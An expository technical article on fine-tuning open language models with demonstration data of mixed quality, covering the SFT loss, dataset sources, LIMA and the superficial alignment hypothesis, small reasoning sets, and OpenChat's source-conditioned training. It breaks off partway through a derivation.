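# Training open language models on demonstrations of mixed quality: effects on capability and alignment

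## Demonstration data of uneven quality, and what training does with it

A chat model usually starts as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Base models hold a great deal of knowledge but make poor assistants. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have.

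Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts paired with answers, known as demonstration data or instruction data, and train the model further on them to make the demonstrated answers more probable. The effect can be large. GPT-3 scored 6.8 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers across 119 unfamiliar tasks; after fine-tuning on about 82,000 examples it had generated itself, it scored 39.9. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard pipeline as pretraining, then SFT, then an optional stage of reinforcement learning from human preferences. Recent open models follow much the same order. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, follows SFT with training on preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked as better) and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

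Good demonstrations cost money, either for human labour or for the use of a strong model, so most open datasets contain a little excellent material and a lot that was included because it was easy to get. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) call these expert and sub-optimal data in *OpenChat*.

### The loss

SFT minimises a quantity called the loss. For every answer in the dataset, take the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the part of the answer that comes before it; take the negative logarithm; add up the results. With $N$ examples, prompts $x_i$, answers $y_i$ and model weights $\theta$:

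$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

The inner sum includes only the answer's tokens, with the prompt as context. It equals the log-probability of the whole answer, so a model with a low loss assigns high probability to the demonstrated answers.

The formula has no term for quality. It multiplies each answer's log-probability by $1/N$, whether an expert or a prankster wrote the answer. Length can affect how much an answer counts, however. *OpenChat* and *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) write the loss without dividing by answer length, so an answer of 350 tokens contributes ten times as many terms as one of 35. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides each answer's sum by its number of tokens, which removes the difference. In both versions, a bad answer counts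 as much as a good one of the same length.

Grouping the examples by prompt makes it plain where this leads. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the share of the demonstrations for prompt $x$ that give answer $y$. The loss for that prompt is then

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The first term, the entropy of the demonstrations, depends only on the data. The second measures the gap between the data and the model, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A perfectly fitted model therefore produces good and bad outputs in the same proportions as its data.

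### Nine bad answers and one good one

Suppose ten demonstrations answer the same question, nine with the same bad answer and one with a good answer. If $q$ is the probability that the model assigns to the good answer, the average loss is $-(0.9\ln(1-q) + 0.1\ln q)$, which has a minimum of about 0.33 at $q = 0.1$. A model that gave the good answer nine times in ten would be far more useful, but its loss on these data would be about 2.08, and further training would lower $q$ back towards 0.1.

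The answer a user gets from the fitted model depends on how the software picks it. Sampling, which draws at random according to the model's probabilities, yields the good answer one time in ten. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely option, never yields it. Sampling can also be adjusted with a temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The good answer turns up about once in eighty draws at a temperature of 0.5 and about once in four at 2, but no temperature makes it more likely than the bad one because, as *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out, this rescaling doesn't change which option is most likely.

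The example relies on the nine bad answers being identical. If they were bad in nine different ways, all ten answers would have a probability of 0.1 and no single answer would be the most likely. Conversely, if eight answers were good but worded differently, and the other two consisted only of "I don't know", eight samples in ten would be good, but the most likely answer would be "I don't know". *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) warns that searching for the most likely output fails when stock replies are common in the data. It recommends using the statistics of many samples to judge whether a model has learned its data, since one poor output is weak evidence.

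The arithmetic shows only what the loss rewards. In real training, no model fits its data perfectly, and few datasets contain ten answers to one prompt. A model has to generalise from good and poor answers to different prompts, and researchers disagree about whether it can outperform its demonstrators in the process.

### Where the demonstrations come from

Users supplied some of the best-known open data. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. LMSYS made the chat model *Vicuna* (2023) by fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on about 70,000 of these conversations, after removing "some inappropriate or low-quality samples". LMSYS did not plan to release the dataset, and others used reproduced copies. The quality is uneven partly because the answers came from different models. In the copy used for *OpenChat*, about 6,000 of some 70,000 conversations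 came from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 score 128 conversations from each group, and the GPT-4 group scored higher overall. GPT-4 was scoring its own answers, but few would dispute the ranking. WildChat, a later collection, is similarly mixed. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to publish the logs, and 76% of the million conversations came from GPT-3.5.

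A second route is to have a stronger model write the data. The *Self-Instruct* procedure starts from 175 tasks written by people, shows a model eight at a time as examples, and has it invent new tasks along with inputs and answers. Simple rules then discard near-duplicates and malformed items. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) simplified this procedure and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 examples for less than $500. The low cost makes this approach appealing, but the trained model picks up the habits of the model that wrote its data. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003 wrote short answers. Newer models used to write data have quirks too. *K2-V2* (2025), whose SFT mix runs to about 10 million documents, reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS occasionally wrote phrases such as "Now to answer as ChatGPT" in its reasoning.

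*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) released a corpus of 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 contributors. Volunteers wrote most of it. Because such a crowd includes careless people and vandals as well as careful people, the project asked contributors to flag spam and rank one another's replies. It also kept a "Trollboard" of the users with the most complaints to guide moderators. Even so, a few very active users wrote a significant part of the text, and the team could not rule out that some had pasted in machine-written entries.

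Researchers have also converted academic test sets into demonstrations by putting an instruction in front of each item. In many of these tasks, the answer is a label or a short phrase. In Flan V2, a large collection of this type, prompts average 356 tokens and answers average 31. A correct answer such as "positive" may teach a model almost nothing about how to help someone draft a letter.

| Dataset | Origin of the answers | Size | Mean answer length (tokens) | Answers flagged as toxic |
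|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | Converted academic tasks | 100,000 examples (sampled) | 31 | no figure |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 examples | 65 | 0.02% |
| Dolly | People, writing from scratch | 15,011 examples | 91 | 0.04% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 46,283 conversations | 212 | 0.45% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT, shared by users | 94,145 conversations | 348 | 0.28% |
| WildChat | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, logged with consent | 1,039,785 conversations | 441 | 5.18% |

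The Flan V2 figures come from *How Far Can Camels Go?* and the others from Zhao and colleagues, who used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag answers.

These datasets are old for the field but still in use. *AutoIndexer* (2026), a paper on a new way of generating text, fine-tunes on a mix that includes Alpaca, Dolly, UltraChat, WizardLM's dataset and other open instruction datasets. Developers of general-purpose models tend to be more selective. The *Tulu 3* (2024) team generally kept existing answers written by a person or a frontier model, took the subset from the best models where a collection allowed it, and removed empty answers and answers about models or their makers. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes quality thresholds that differ by source, with little filtering of curated proprietary data and much heavier filtering of some open datasets.

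### Three kinds of poor answer

"Low quality" covers at least three largely unrelated faults. An answer can be thin or badly styled, like a one-word reply to a request for advice. It can be false. It can also be harmful, and a harmful answer may well be fluent, detailed and accurate.

Thinness is the easiest to measure. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) criticize the field for invoking data quality without specifying it, and they test four simple measures. They sorted the examples in two instruction datasets by each measure, split them into three groups with roughly equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The most reliable predictor of useful training was the length of the answer relative to the prompt. This result is suggestive at best, because the runs were short and used a single random seed,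 and the scores from a judge model (a language model that grades answers) overlapped heavily between groups. It also concerns only thinness, since a long, confident falsehood can have the same length ratio as a long, correct explanation.

False answers take more work to find. An expert on the *Self-Instruct* team checked 200 of the generated examples by hand and judged only 58% of the answers correct and acceptable. The team still thought the data useful because most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly right. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to teach a model what an answer looks like, but weak if the model is meant to be truthful. Alpaca, fine-tuned on data from the same kind of pipeline, wrongly answered in a well-formed sentence that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, and Taori and colleagues reported that it hallucinated more often than its teacher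 model.

Harmful answers are concentrated in data collected from real users. In WildChat, at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 6.58% of the chatbot's turns as toxic, but both flagged only 2.5%. When the researchers inspected items that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so a developer who filters with a single classifier will leave many toxic turns in the data. Most of the toxic user turns were sexual. Such classifiers probably catch little of the dangerous advice that is politely worded.

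A label such as "GPT-3.5" records which model wrote an answer, not which of these faults, if any, the answer has. Quality also depends on the model being trained, so the same data can be expert for one model and sub-optimal for another. The *Olmo 3* team took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and fine-tuned it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model that averaged 83.2 on their tests. The smaller model's average fell from 70.3 to 64.5, with losses on every test. The new answers would have been expert data for Alpaca, but the team conjectures that they were weaker than the ones this model had already learned from.

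### Two senses of "alignment"

Papers on fine-tuning often say that SFT "aligns" a model, which can mean either that the model does what the user asks or that it avoids harmful, deceptive or dangerous behaviour. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the word in roughly the first sense when it describes SFT as a means of aligning models with human preferences by imitating desired responses. Kilcher and colleagues include both senses when they require that a system serve its intended purpose and adhere to ethical and safety standards. Using the terms "instruction following" and "safety" avoids confusing the two.

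A model can come close to its teacher in answer quality without being safe. In a blind comparison by its five student authors, Alpaca beat its teacher, text-davinci-003, in 90 cases and lost in 89. They wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures, and they later took the public demo down, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. LMSYS claimed that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on an evaluation it called non-scientific, and said in the same post that it had not optimised the model enough to guarantee safety.

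Instruction-following and safety scores can move in opposite directions. Between the SFT and preference-training stages of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, rose from 42.2 to 69.7, while the score on the Olmo team's safety tests fell from 92.1 to 88.9. This is a small loss in a single model, but a paper that reported only the AlpacaEval score would not have shown it. *OpenChat* tests only instruction following and exam questions. Its ethics statement claims that better instruction following can make responses safer, but the paper includes no experiment to support this.

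### What to do with a mixed dataset

One approach is to keep a small set of excellent examples and discard the rest. Its supporters cite a 2023 result, known as LIMA, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* summarises as 1,000 curated examples matching 50,000 or more noisy ones. A second approach, used by OpenChat, keeps every example, labels it by source or quality, and requests the best label when the model is in use. A third also keeps the whole dataset but gives better examples or tokens more weight in the loss. A fourth puts variety ahead of selection. Its supporters can cite Wang and colleagues' comparison of twelve open datasets, in which no single dataset was best at everything and mixtures did best on average.

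These views differ on whether anyone can measure quality well enough to select, label or weight examples by it, and on whether a model that imitates mediocre demonstrators can outperform them. They also differ on whether poor examples that barely affect instruction following do more damage to safety and honesty.

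## The case for a small, carefully chosen set

People who want to discard most of a mixed dataset usually start from what Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and that alignment (here mostly meaning instruction following) then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue any kind of text it was trained on, including encyclopaedia articles, forum arguments and exam papers. On this account, fine-tuning trains it to respond consistently in the style of a helpful assistant.

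If a base model can already explain photosynthesis, the demonstrations only have to show it that a question calls for an explanation. That lesson is much simpler than biology and is the same for every subject, so a modest number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues draw this conclusion as a corollary of the hypothesis. The case for discarding the remaining data also assumes that worse examples do harm. The SFT loss gives some reason to believe this, because a well-fitted model reproduces the mix of styles in its data. A thousand excellent answers in a consistent style give the model one style to imitate, and adding 50,000 careless ones would mostly dilute it. Anyone who accepts this argument should spend their budget on choosing and polishing a few examples.

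The argument seems weakest when it extends from how a model responds to what it can do. A base model may have learned all the relevant facts and still need a lot of further training before it can use them in a long proof.

### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from a collection of academic tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They were as strict about style as about substance. A Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer to its question, score at least 10, and run 1,200 to 4,096 characters, and it could not use the first person or refer to other answers.

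Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. The comparison with the fifth model is more informative, because the team had fine-tuned the same LLaMA base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. LIMA generally beat it, probably because of the difference in demonstration data. However, members of the team wrote 230 of the test prompts, after significant contact with the colleagues who had written training prompts.

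A smaller experiment fits the hypothesis even better. The 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in live chats. Adding 30 conversations to the data and retraining reduced failures to 1 of 46 turns and raised the share of excellent turns from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples are very unlikely to have taught the model to follow a conversation from scratch. Using so few examples worked less well for safety. With 13 full or partial refusals in its training set, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

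To find out why so few examples were enough, the team varied quality, diversity and quantity separately. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on each dataset and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, applying the filters raised the average grade by 0.5 points. Filtered Stack Exchange data, which covers many kinds of question, also led to significantly higher grades than the same amount of wikiHow data, in which every prompt asks how to do something. Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data as much as 16-fold made no difference to the grade.

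The half-point effect of quality is substantial on a six-point scale. However, the filters removed short answers, chatty answers and stray links as well as answers that readers had scored poorly, so the experiment mostly tests thin and badly styled demonstrations and reveals little about false ones. The diversity comparison is also confounded, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because the two websites differ in more than the range of their questions. LIMA is best known for finding that scores stayed flat as the amount of data grew, but that result depends on whether ChatGPT's helpfulness ratings can detect what more data might improve.

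### Automatic selection and the small reasoning sets

Zhou and colleagues conceded that writing and choosing examples by hand is laborious and hard to scale up. Others soon tried to automate the selection. *AlpaGasus* (2023) selected about 9,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples and reported that models fine-tuned on them clearly beat models fine-tuned on the full set, at two model sizes and on four test sets. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) scored examples for complexity and quality and also selected for diversity. Its models, called Deita, matched or beat the best open models trained on ten times as many examples. Neither result is very surprising for data like Alpaca's, which contained many wrong answers that a filter could remove.

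In early 2025, two teams extended the idea to competition mathematics, where most researchers had assumed that models needed many training examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking generate reasoning and a solution for each. They removed badly formatted items, then every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they drew 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

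The table gives their results and those they list for other models. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions. "Budget forcing" means making the model think longer by appending "Wait" when it would otherwise stop.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
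| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (s1's starting point) | none added | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's r1-distill | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Training on the 1,000 chosen examples brought a large gain. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial further improvement, and a random 1,000 did much worse. This is good evidence that most of this pool was redundant, but weaker evidence that 1,000 examples are enough in general, since r1-distill did better on all three tests with 800 times as many. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match r1-distill. Of the two models trained on 17,000 examples, one scored higher than s1 on AIME and the other lower, but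 AIME has only 30 problems, and Bespoke-32B's lead amounts to two of them. The developers also used different teacher models, which may matter as much as the number of examples.

Supporters of small sets often cite s1 as a success for data quality, which in this case meant hard, varied and cleanly formatted examples. Correctness was not a selection criterion. A judge model marked only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 set as correct, and the team kept the wrong ones because they wanted to demonstrate a process of reasoning.

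*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH after fine-tuning on 817 examples, against 6.5% and 59.2% for an earlier model fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many. The team adapts Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis to reasoning, arguing that if pretraining has covered a subject thoroughly, the number of demonstrations needed depends on how well they show the model to use what it knows, and the difficulty of the task sets no minimum. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the two models' data differed in kind as well as amount. LIMO's demonstrations contain extended chains of reasoning, which the team considers essential. Finding the 817 problems also took a lot of filtering. The team started with tens of millions and discarded those that a series of models, including DeepSeek's R1, could solve too easily.

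Most developers of more recent open models have not adopted the thousand-example approach. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open 7-billion-parameter model from two institutes in Zhongguancun, describes an SFT set of 4.9 million examples, and K2-V2's is larger. The ZGCM model scores 97.1% on MATH-500, higher than s1, with less than a quarter of the parameters. Its pretraining was also very different, so the size of its SFT set can't fully explain the higher score.

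### A 2026 test with a million examples

The ZGCM team nonetheless present their work as support for selection. They made three versions of one pool of demonstrations, quickly fine-tuned the same base checkpoint on each, and compared the results on six benchmarks. They checked the first version only for formatting and structure. For the second, they removed examples that a quality filter had marked for review or deletion, and for the third they kept only those that passed the strictest checks.

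| | Minimal processing | Broader filtering | Strictest filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | about 2.08 million | about 1.833 million | about 1.145 million |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 72.64 | 71.20 | 71.94 |
| MATH-500 | 74.12 | 77.63 | 75.43 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 58.49 | 65.08 | 68.59 |
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 72.63 | 70.60 | 71.50 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 73.78 | 65.00 | 67.56 |
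| MBPP+ (programming) | 55.03 | 58.36 | 57.94 |
| Mean | 67.78 | 67.98 | 68.83 |

The 0.85-point rise in the mean between the two filtered versions is too small to support the team's conclusion that quality matters more than volume in SFT. They report one training run per version and no error bars. On a test of 500 questions, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of questions alone, more than twice the gap. The same caution applies to MATH-500, where the broader filter scored 2.2 points higher than the strictest one.

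The mean also depends heavily on one benchmark. Compared with minimal processing, the strictest filtering gained 10.10 points on BBH but did worse on three of the other five tests, including a drop of 6.22 on HumanEval+. Without BBH, the means are 69.64, 68.56 and 68.87, with the least filtered version scoring highest. The BBH gain is probably too large to be noise from the choice of questions, but filtering may not be the only way to get it. The team later retrained a model on a mix that included explicit reasoning, and its BBH score rose by 10.99 points and its MBPP+ score by 20.90. This appears to be the minimally processed model, since five of the starting scores are identical. The team cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the kind of answer in the data can affect these scores at least as much as the strictness of the filter.

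The experiment also lacks a random subset of 1.145 million examples for comparison, so it can't separate the benefit of better examples from the effect of having fewer. It does support the more modest but useful conclusion that the team could discard 45% of the pool without hurting the average. The smallest version was more than a thousand times the size of LIMA's dataset, so the experiment doesn't test whether a tiny set is enough.

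### Does more data keep helping?

The most direct challenge to the hypothesis comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly according to a power law:

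$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the estimated values were $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The curve gives an accuracy of about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with the full 7,500. Returns diminish quickly, since doubling the accuracy takes about 200 times as many examples, but there is no plateau in this range. The same model improved much more slowly at coding, where $b = 23.43$ and ten times the data raised the score by only about a tenth.

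The team also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would predict, but reasoning errors continued to fall. This is evidence against the hypothesis, which implies that ability should stop improving once a model has learned the style.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on how Zhou and colleagues measured success. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using the LIMA paper's grading prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time. A judge that can miss a threefold difference in accuracy could easily miss an improvement from extra data, so LIMA's finding that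 scores didn't rise with more examples may show only that style had stopped improving.

The evidence on knowledge is less clear. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training cutoff and fine-tuned two models on the events: the base model and a version already trained to answer questions in several steps. Accuracy on direct questions rose from 8% to 65% for the base model and from 32% to 81% for the multi-step model. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts. This contradicts a strict reading of the hypothesis, though Zhou and colleagues claimed only that knowledge is learned "almost entirely" in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues also argue that the earlier training helped the model absorb new facts. These figures don't show that, because the multi-step model started higher but gained fewer points. Their case is stronger on questions that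 included the event in the prompt and required a further step of reasoning, where the multi-step model rose from 27% to 71% and the base model only from 12% to 34%.

None of this supports keeping poor data. The maths models improved with more good examples of the task they were tested on. For instruction following, the team compared Dolly with Conifer, a dataset whose prompts contain detailed constraints like those in the IFEval test. Llama-3 8B's curves have almost the same $a$ for both datasets, but using ten times as many examples raised the score by about 21% with Conifer and 12% with Dolly. More data helped most when it was relevant, so the results are evidence against LIMA's small number of examples but are compatible with careful selection.

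Other critics have tried to measure superficiality inside the model. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from a change to its final layer alone. Such a change was enough to match an aligned model on safety and toxicity tests but left a gap on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models token by token and found that an ordinary chat model's choices come closer to its base model's as an answer gets longer. When they compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with small non-reasoning ones, the rate of disagreement fell to about 20% of tokens over the course of an answer and then climbed back to about 30%. They conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. But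 the models disagreed mostly on words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences, which a defender of LIMO could take as evidence that reasoning is partly a habit of style.

Part of the quarrel is over what "superficial" means, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, set out to fix a definition. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with access to the model:

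$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program includes any prompt, training data or new weights it uses. The hypothesis then becomes that, given a pretrained model, many tasks need only a short program instead of a very long one. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues still accept Raghavendra and colleagues' point about saturation. They got Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% with about 150 kilobytes, but their largest programs did little better, which suggests to them that further gains may take far more information. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights.

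This definition makes the hypothesis defensible, but the hypothesis no longer implies that a few demonstrations are enough, which was its appeal. The definition measures the length of the finished program and ignores the work of finding it. Some of the short programs are small sets of weights trained on a much larger dataset, so a model could be superficially adaptable in this sense and still need many demonstrations.

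The meaning of "pretraining" has also shifted. Muennighoff and colleagues started with a model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. Before any SFT, the ZGCM team trained on text drawn from a pool that included about 35 million reasoning examples. A small set may work in such cases because earlier training already supplied the demonstrations it leaves out.

Small sets may also be enough when SFT only prepares a model for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that minimal demonstrations of form alone taught a model the required structure, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model, and the paper only hypothesizes that larger models might need even less guidance.

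## The case for keeping everything and labelling it by source: OpenChat

Discarding the weaker examples in a dataset gives a model a consistent style to imitate, but it also removes whatever those examples could have taught. Labelling every example with its source is meant to avoid this trade-off. The model can then learn each source's style separately and still learn from the wider range of questions that the weaker examples cover.

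The OpenChat team first tried strict filtering. In July 2023, Wang and colleagues released a chat model under the slogan "Less is More", having fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on only about 6,000 GPT-4 conversations selected from about 90,000 on ShareGPT. In GPT-4-based judging, its answers beat those of text-davinci-003 on 80.9% of AlpacaEval's prompts. For their next release, they started from the same base model but kept about 80,000 conversations and labelled them by source, and the win rate rose to 85.0%. This suggests that the discarded conversations were useful for training, although the comparison was not controlled, because the two models also differed in data cleaning and prompt format.

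The OpenChat paper came out later in 2023 and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. It uses Llama 2 13B, a newer base model from Meta, and its method is called conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning, or C-RLFT.

### Tags instead of scores

ShareGPT records which model took part in each conversation, so nobody has to read or rate the answers to label them. Wang and colleagues put the label in the role names that mark each speaker. In the GPT-4 conversations, "GPT4 User" introduces each question and "GPT4 Assistant" introduces each answer. In the rest, the names begin with "GPT3". When someone uses the trained model, the software always supplies the GPT-4 names.

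C-RLFT draws on offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour instead of by trial and error. Researchers in that field had found that a model trained on both good and bad behaviour, with each example labelled by its outcome, can often behave well when given a good outcome as its target. C-RLFT labels each example by its source instead.

Despite its name, C-RLFT lacks the usual components of reinforcement learning. It needs no preference pairs or reward model, and the model doesn't generate answers during training. It also saves memory by not keeping a copy of the original model loaded, which standard methods do to measure how far the new model has drifted. Wang and colleagues reported that training one of the Llama 2 releases took 10 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

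### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts with a reward that depends only on the source of the answer. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a source $c$,

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = \text{GPT-4} \\ \alpha & \text{if } c = \text{GPT-3.5} \end{cases} \qquad (\alpha < 1)$$

The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ (a distribution over answers, given the prompt and the tag) that maximises

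$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_c(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_c)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second penalizes the policy for departing from $\pi_c$, the distribution of source $c$'s answers in the dataset, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally penalises departures from the base model. Wang and colleagues penalise departures from $\pi_c$ instead, for two reasons. Open base models were often worse than GPT-3.5, so even the sub-optimal conversations were a better reference. The source-conditioned distribution also contains information about quality, which they hoped would make up for the crude reward.

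To find the maximum, write the penalty out as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_c)$ and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_c(y\mid x,c)\,e^{r_c(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't generally add up to 1. Dividing by their total, $Z(x,c)$, fixes this:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,c) = \frac{\pi_c(y\mid x,c)\,e^{r_c(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x,c)}, \qquad Z(x,c) = \sum_y \pi_c(y\mid x,c)\,e^{r_c(x,y)/\beta}$$

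The objective then becomes $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x,c) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy and the divergence is never negative, the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. The paper's appendix derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. An intermediate line in that derivation has a sign error, but the final result is correct.

A neural network still has to learn this ideal distribution. The team fits the network $\pi_\theta$ by minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which amounts to maximising the average log-probability of answers drawn from $\pi^*$. The dataset contains answers drawn from $\pi_c$ instead. However, an answer's probability under $\pi^*$ is its probability under $\pi_c$ multiplied by $e^{r_c/\beta}/Z$, so giving each example that weight corrects for the difference. The paper leaves out $Z$ and arrives at

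$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{c_i}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i, c_i), \qquad w_c = e^{r_c/\beta}$$

This is reward-weighted regression, which researchers had earlier used for robot control. It is the ordinary SFT loss with a source tag added to the context and a weight on each example.

The team set the weights directly, at 1 for GPT-4 conversations and 0.1 for GPT-3.5 conversations, so they never had to choose $\alpha$ or $\beta$. A ratio of ten corresponds to $(1-\alpha)/\beta = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which many pairs of values satisfy.

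Weighting raises the expert share of the data from about 9% to about 48%. The dataset has about 6,000 expert conversations from GPT-4 and 64,000 conversations from GPT-3.5. After weighting, the GPT-4 conversations still count as 6,000, while the GPT-3.5 conversations count as 6,400. These shares are by conversation, and the shares by token would differ if one model's answers were longer.

### Why the reward cancels out

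Reward-weighted regression can improve on its data when different answers to the same prompt receive different rewards. Suppose a source gives two answers equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of $\alpha$. With the ratio of ten, $\pi^*$ would make the better answer ten times as likely as the other, with a probability of 10/11.

This can't happen in C-RLFT, because the reward is constant within a source. Every answer with the GPT-4 tag earns 1, and every answer with the GPT-3.5 tag earns $\alpha$. The reward factor is therefore the same in every term of $Z$ and comes out of the sum:

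$$Z(x,c) = e^{r_c/\beta}\sum_y \pi_c(y\mid x,c) = e^{r_c/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x,c) = \frac{\pi_c(y\mid x,c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{e^{r_c/\beta}} = \pi_c(y\mid x,c)$$

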